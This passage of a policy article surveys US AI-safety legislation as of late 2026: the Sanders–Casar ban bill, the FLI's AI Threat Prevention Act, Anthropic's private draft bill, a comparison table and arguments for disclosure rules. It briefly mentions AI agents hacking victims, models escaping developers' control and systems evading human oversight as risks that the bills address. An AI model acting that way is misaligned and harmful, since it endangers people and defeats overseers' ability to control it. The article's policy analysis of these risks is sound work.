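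Other bills would strengthen remedies after harm occurs. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, and separately Trahan, want to let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the developers and operators. These bills would help victims of an incident like the one at Hugging Face, where investigators could identify the developer.

Among these pending bills, only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would impose a full permission requirement. Companies would need authorization from a new federal department to develop or distribute certain advanced models, and the department would have to approve each model before deployment, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, and people who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.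 Sanders's stated concern is loss of control, so his argument for the bill does not depend on jailbreaks. The bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to break into secured systems. If that criterion alone were enough, models that already existed in 2026 would count as superintelligence.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the newest proposal, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, on 4 December. It would require independent safety testing before developers use or deploy a system, and would ban the most dangerous systems. The requirement to test before internal use meets METR's minimum. The institute's stated reasons are cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and systems that evade human control. In 2023 it had called for licensing and cited a jailbreak in support.

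### A bill written by a company

Anthropic has drafted a bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, the bill would require developers to test models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents. Outside evaluators would review each developer and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department.

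The government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend the model.

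Amodei had called for an agency like the FAA, but the draft is much weaker because a model would stay on sale unless a judge ordered otherwise. Anthropic had an interest in requiring a judge's approval, since the draft would have made the June order against its own models much harder to issue. Baker Botts notes that no known incident has caused deaths or damage on the scale the draft requires. But the test concerns foreseeable risk, so the government would not need to wait for such an incident.

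The draft would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, as would the July version of the FRONTIER Act. Both have a 72-hour deadline and thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The thresholds come from California's law, so the resemblance is not evidence that Anthropic wrote the congressional bill.

The table sorts the measures by the kinds of rule defined at the start.

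| Measure | Kind of rule | Status in early December 2026 | Leaky safeguards as a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | Regulator's permission | Never enacted | Cited by supporters |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Voluntary testing and disclosure | Unenforceable promises | In part |
| Biden's executive order, 2023 | Disclosure duty | Revoked in 2025 | Yes, in its definition of dangerous models |
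| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Standard to meet before release, with penalties | Vetoed | Not directly |
| EU AI Act | Testing, disclosure and risk-reduction duties; power to restrict or withdraw; fines | In force | In part, through the code of practice |
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure duty, with penalties | In force | Not directly |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Disclosure duty, with penalties | Passed; New York's starts in January 2027 | Both follow California's approach |
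| Trump's June 2026 order | Voluntary testing | Signed | No; hacking ability |
| FRONTIER Act | Disclosure duty, outside verification, emergency order | Trahan is rewriting it | No; catastrophic risk in general |
| Senate draft | Duty of care and power to block a release | No text by mid-September | No; catastrophic risk in general |
| Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act | Shutdown order after an incident | Not enacted | No; systems that cause disasters |
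| Sanders–Casar bill | Regulator's permission and a ban | In committee | No; loss of control |
| Anthropic's draft | Testing and disclosure duty; court order in an emergency | Private draft | No; severe risks in general |
| AI Threat Prevention Act | Testing before use or release, and a ban | Published by a nonprofit | No; dangerous abilities and loss of control |

### Why disclosure has prevailed

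*Trust but Verify* gives the best defense of California's choice. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so the law lets them design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives officials ways to check it. The results can then inform stricter rules. The case for requiring approval rests on a weak premise, that testers can tell which models are safe enough, so a legislature that doubts the tests can require companies to publish them without basing any decisions on them.

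The report does not present SB 53 as sufficient. It calls for California to build its capacity for evaluating models and to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the report's writers, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, is at OpenAI, both companies that such laws regulate. The report discloses these moves, which came after their work on it.

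Politics also favored disclosure. SB 1047, which could have stopped a release, had failed even in California. Leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks, so they lost little when the law required them, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53. A disclosure duty also does honest users no harm, because it does not delay products. After the government suspended Fable without a clear legal procedure, an emergency power appealed both to people who wanted the government to be able to act and to people who wanted limits on how it acted.

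Industry groups care more about having one set of rules than about the exact duties. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI. In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the proposed three-year freeze, warning that technology companies would use it to get state measures struck down in court.

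Some critics think it is not enough to require disclosure and give the government emergency powers. The Future of Life Institute wants dangerous systems tested before anyone uses them, and Sanders wants to require a regulator's approval. Their objection is strongest when harm comes without warning. If the deployment safety problem is as serious as Anderljung and colleagues feared, the government will often learn of a failure only after it causes harm.

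According to Lau and colleagues, a roadmap from Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, combines mandatory incident reporting, authority to halt catastrophically risky models, and liability rules for harm. The combination addresses one complaint about disclosure, that a company can accurately describe a weak safeguard and pay nothing when it fails.

The new Congress will include Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and now proposes safety standards with independent checks and fines for violations. Trump will still be able to veto bills. Trahan's rewritten FRONTIER Act would reportedly expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. The expanded reporting could matter for leaky safeguards if it covered serious jailbreaks that testers find before anyone gets hurt. Neither SB 53 nor the July bill requires developers to report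 those as incidents.
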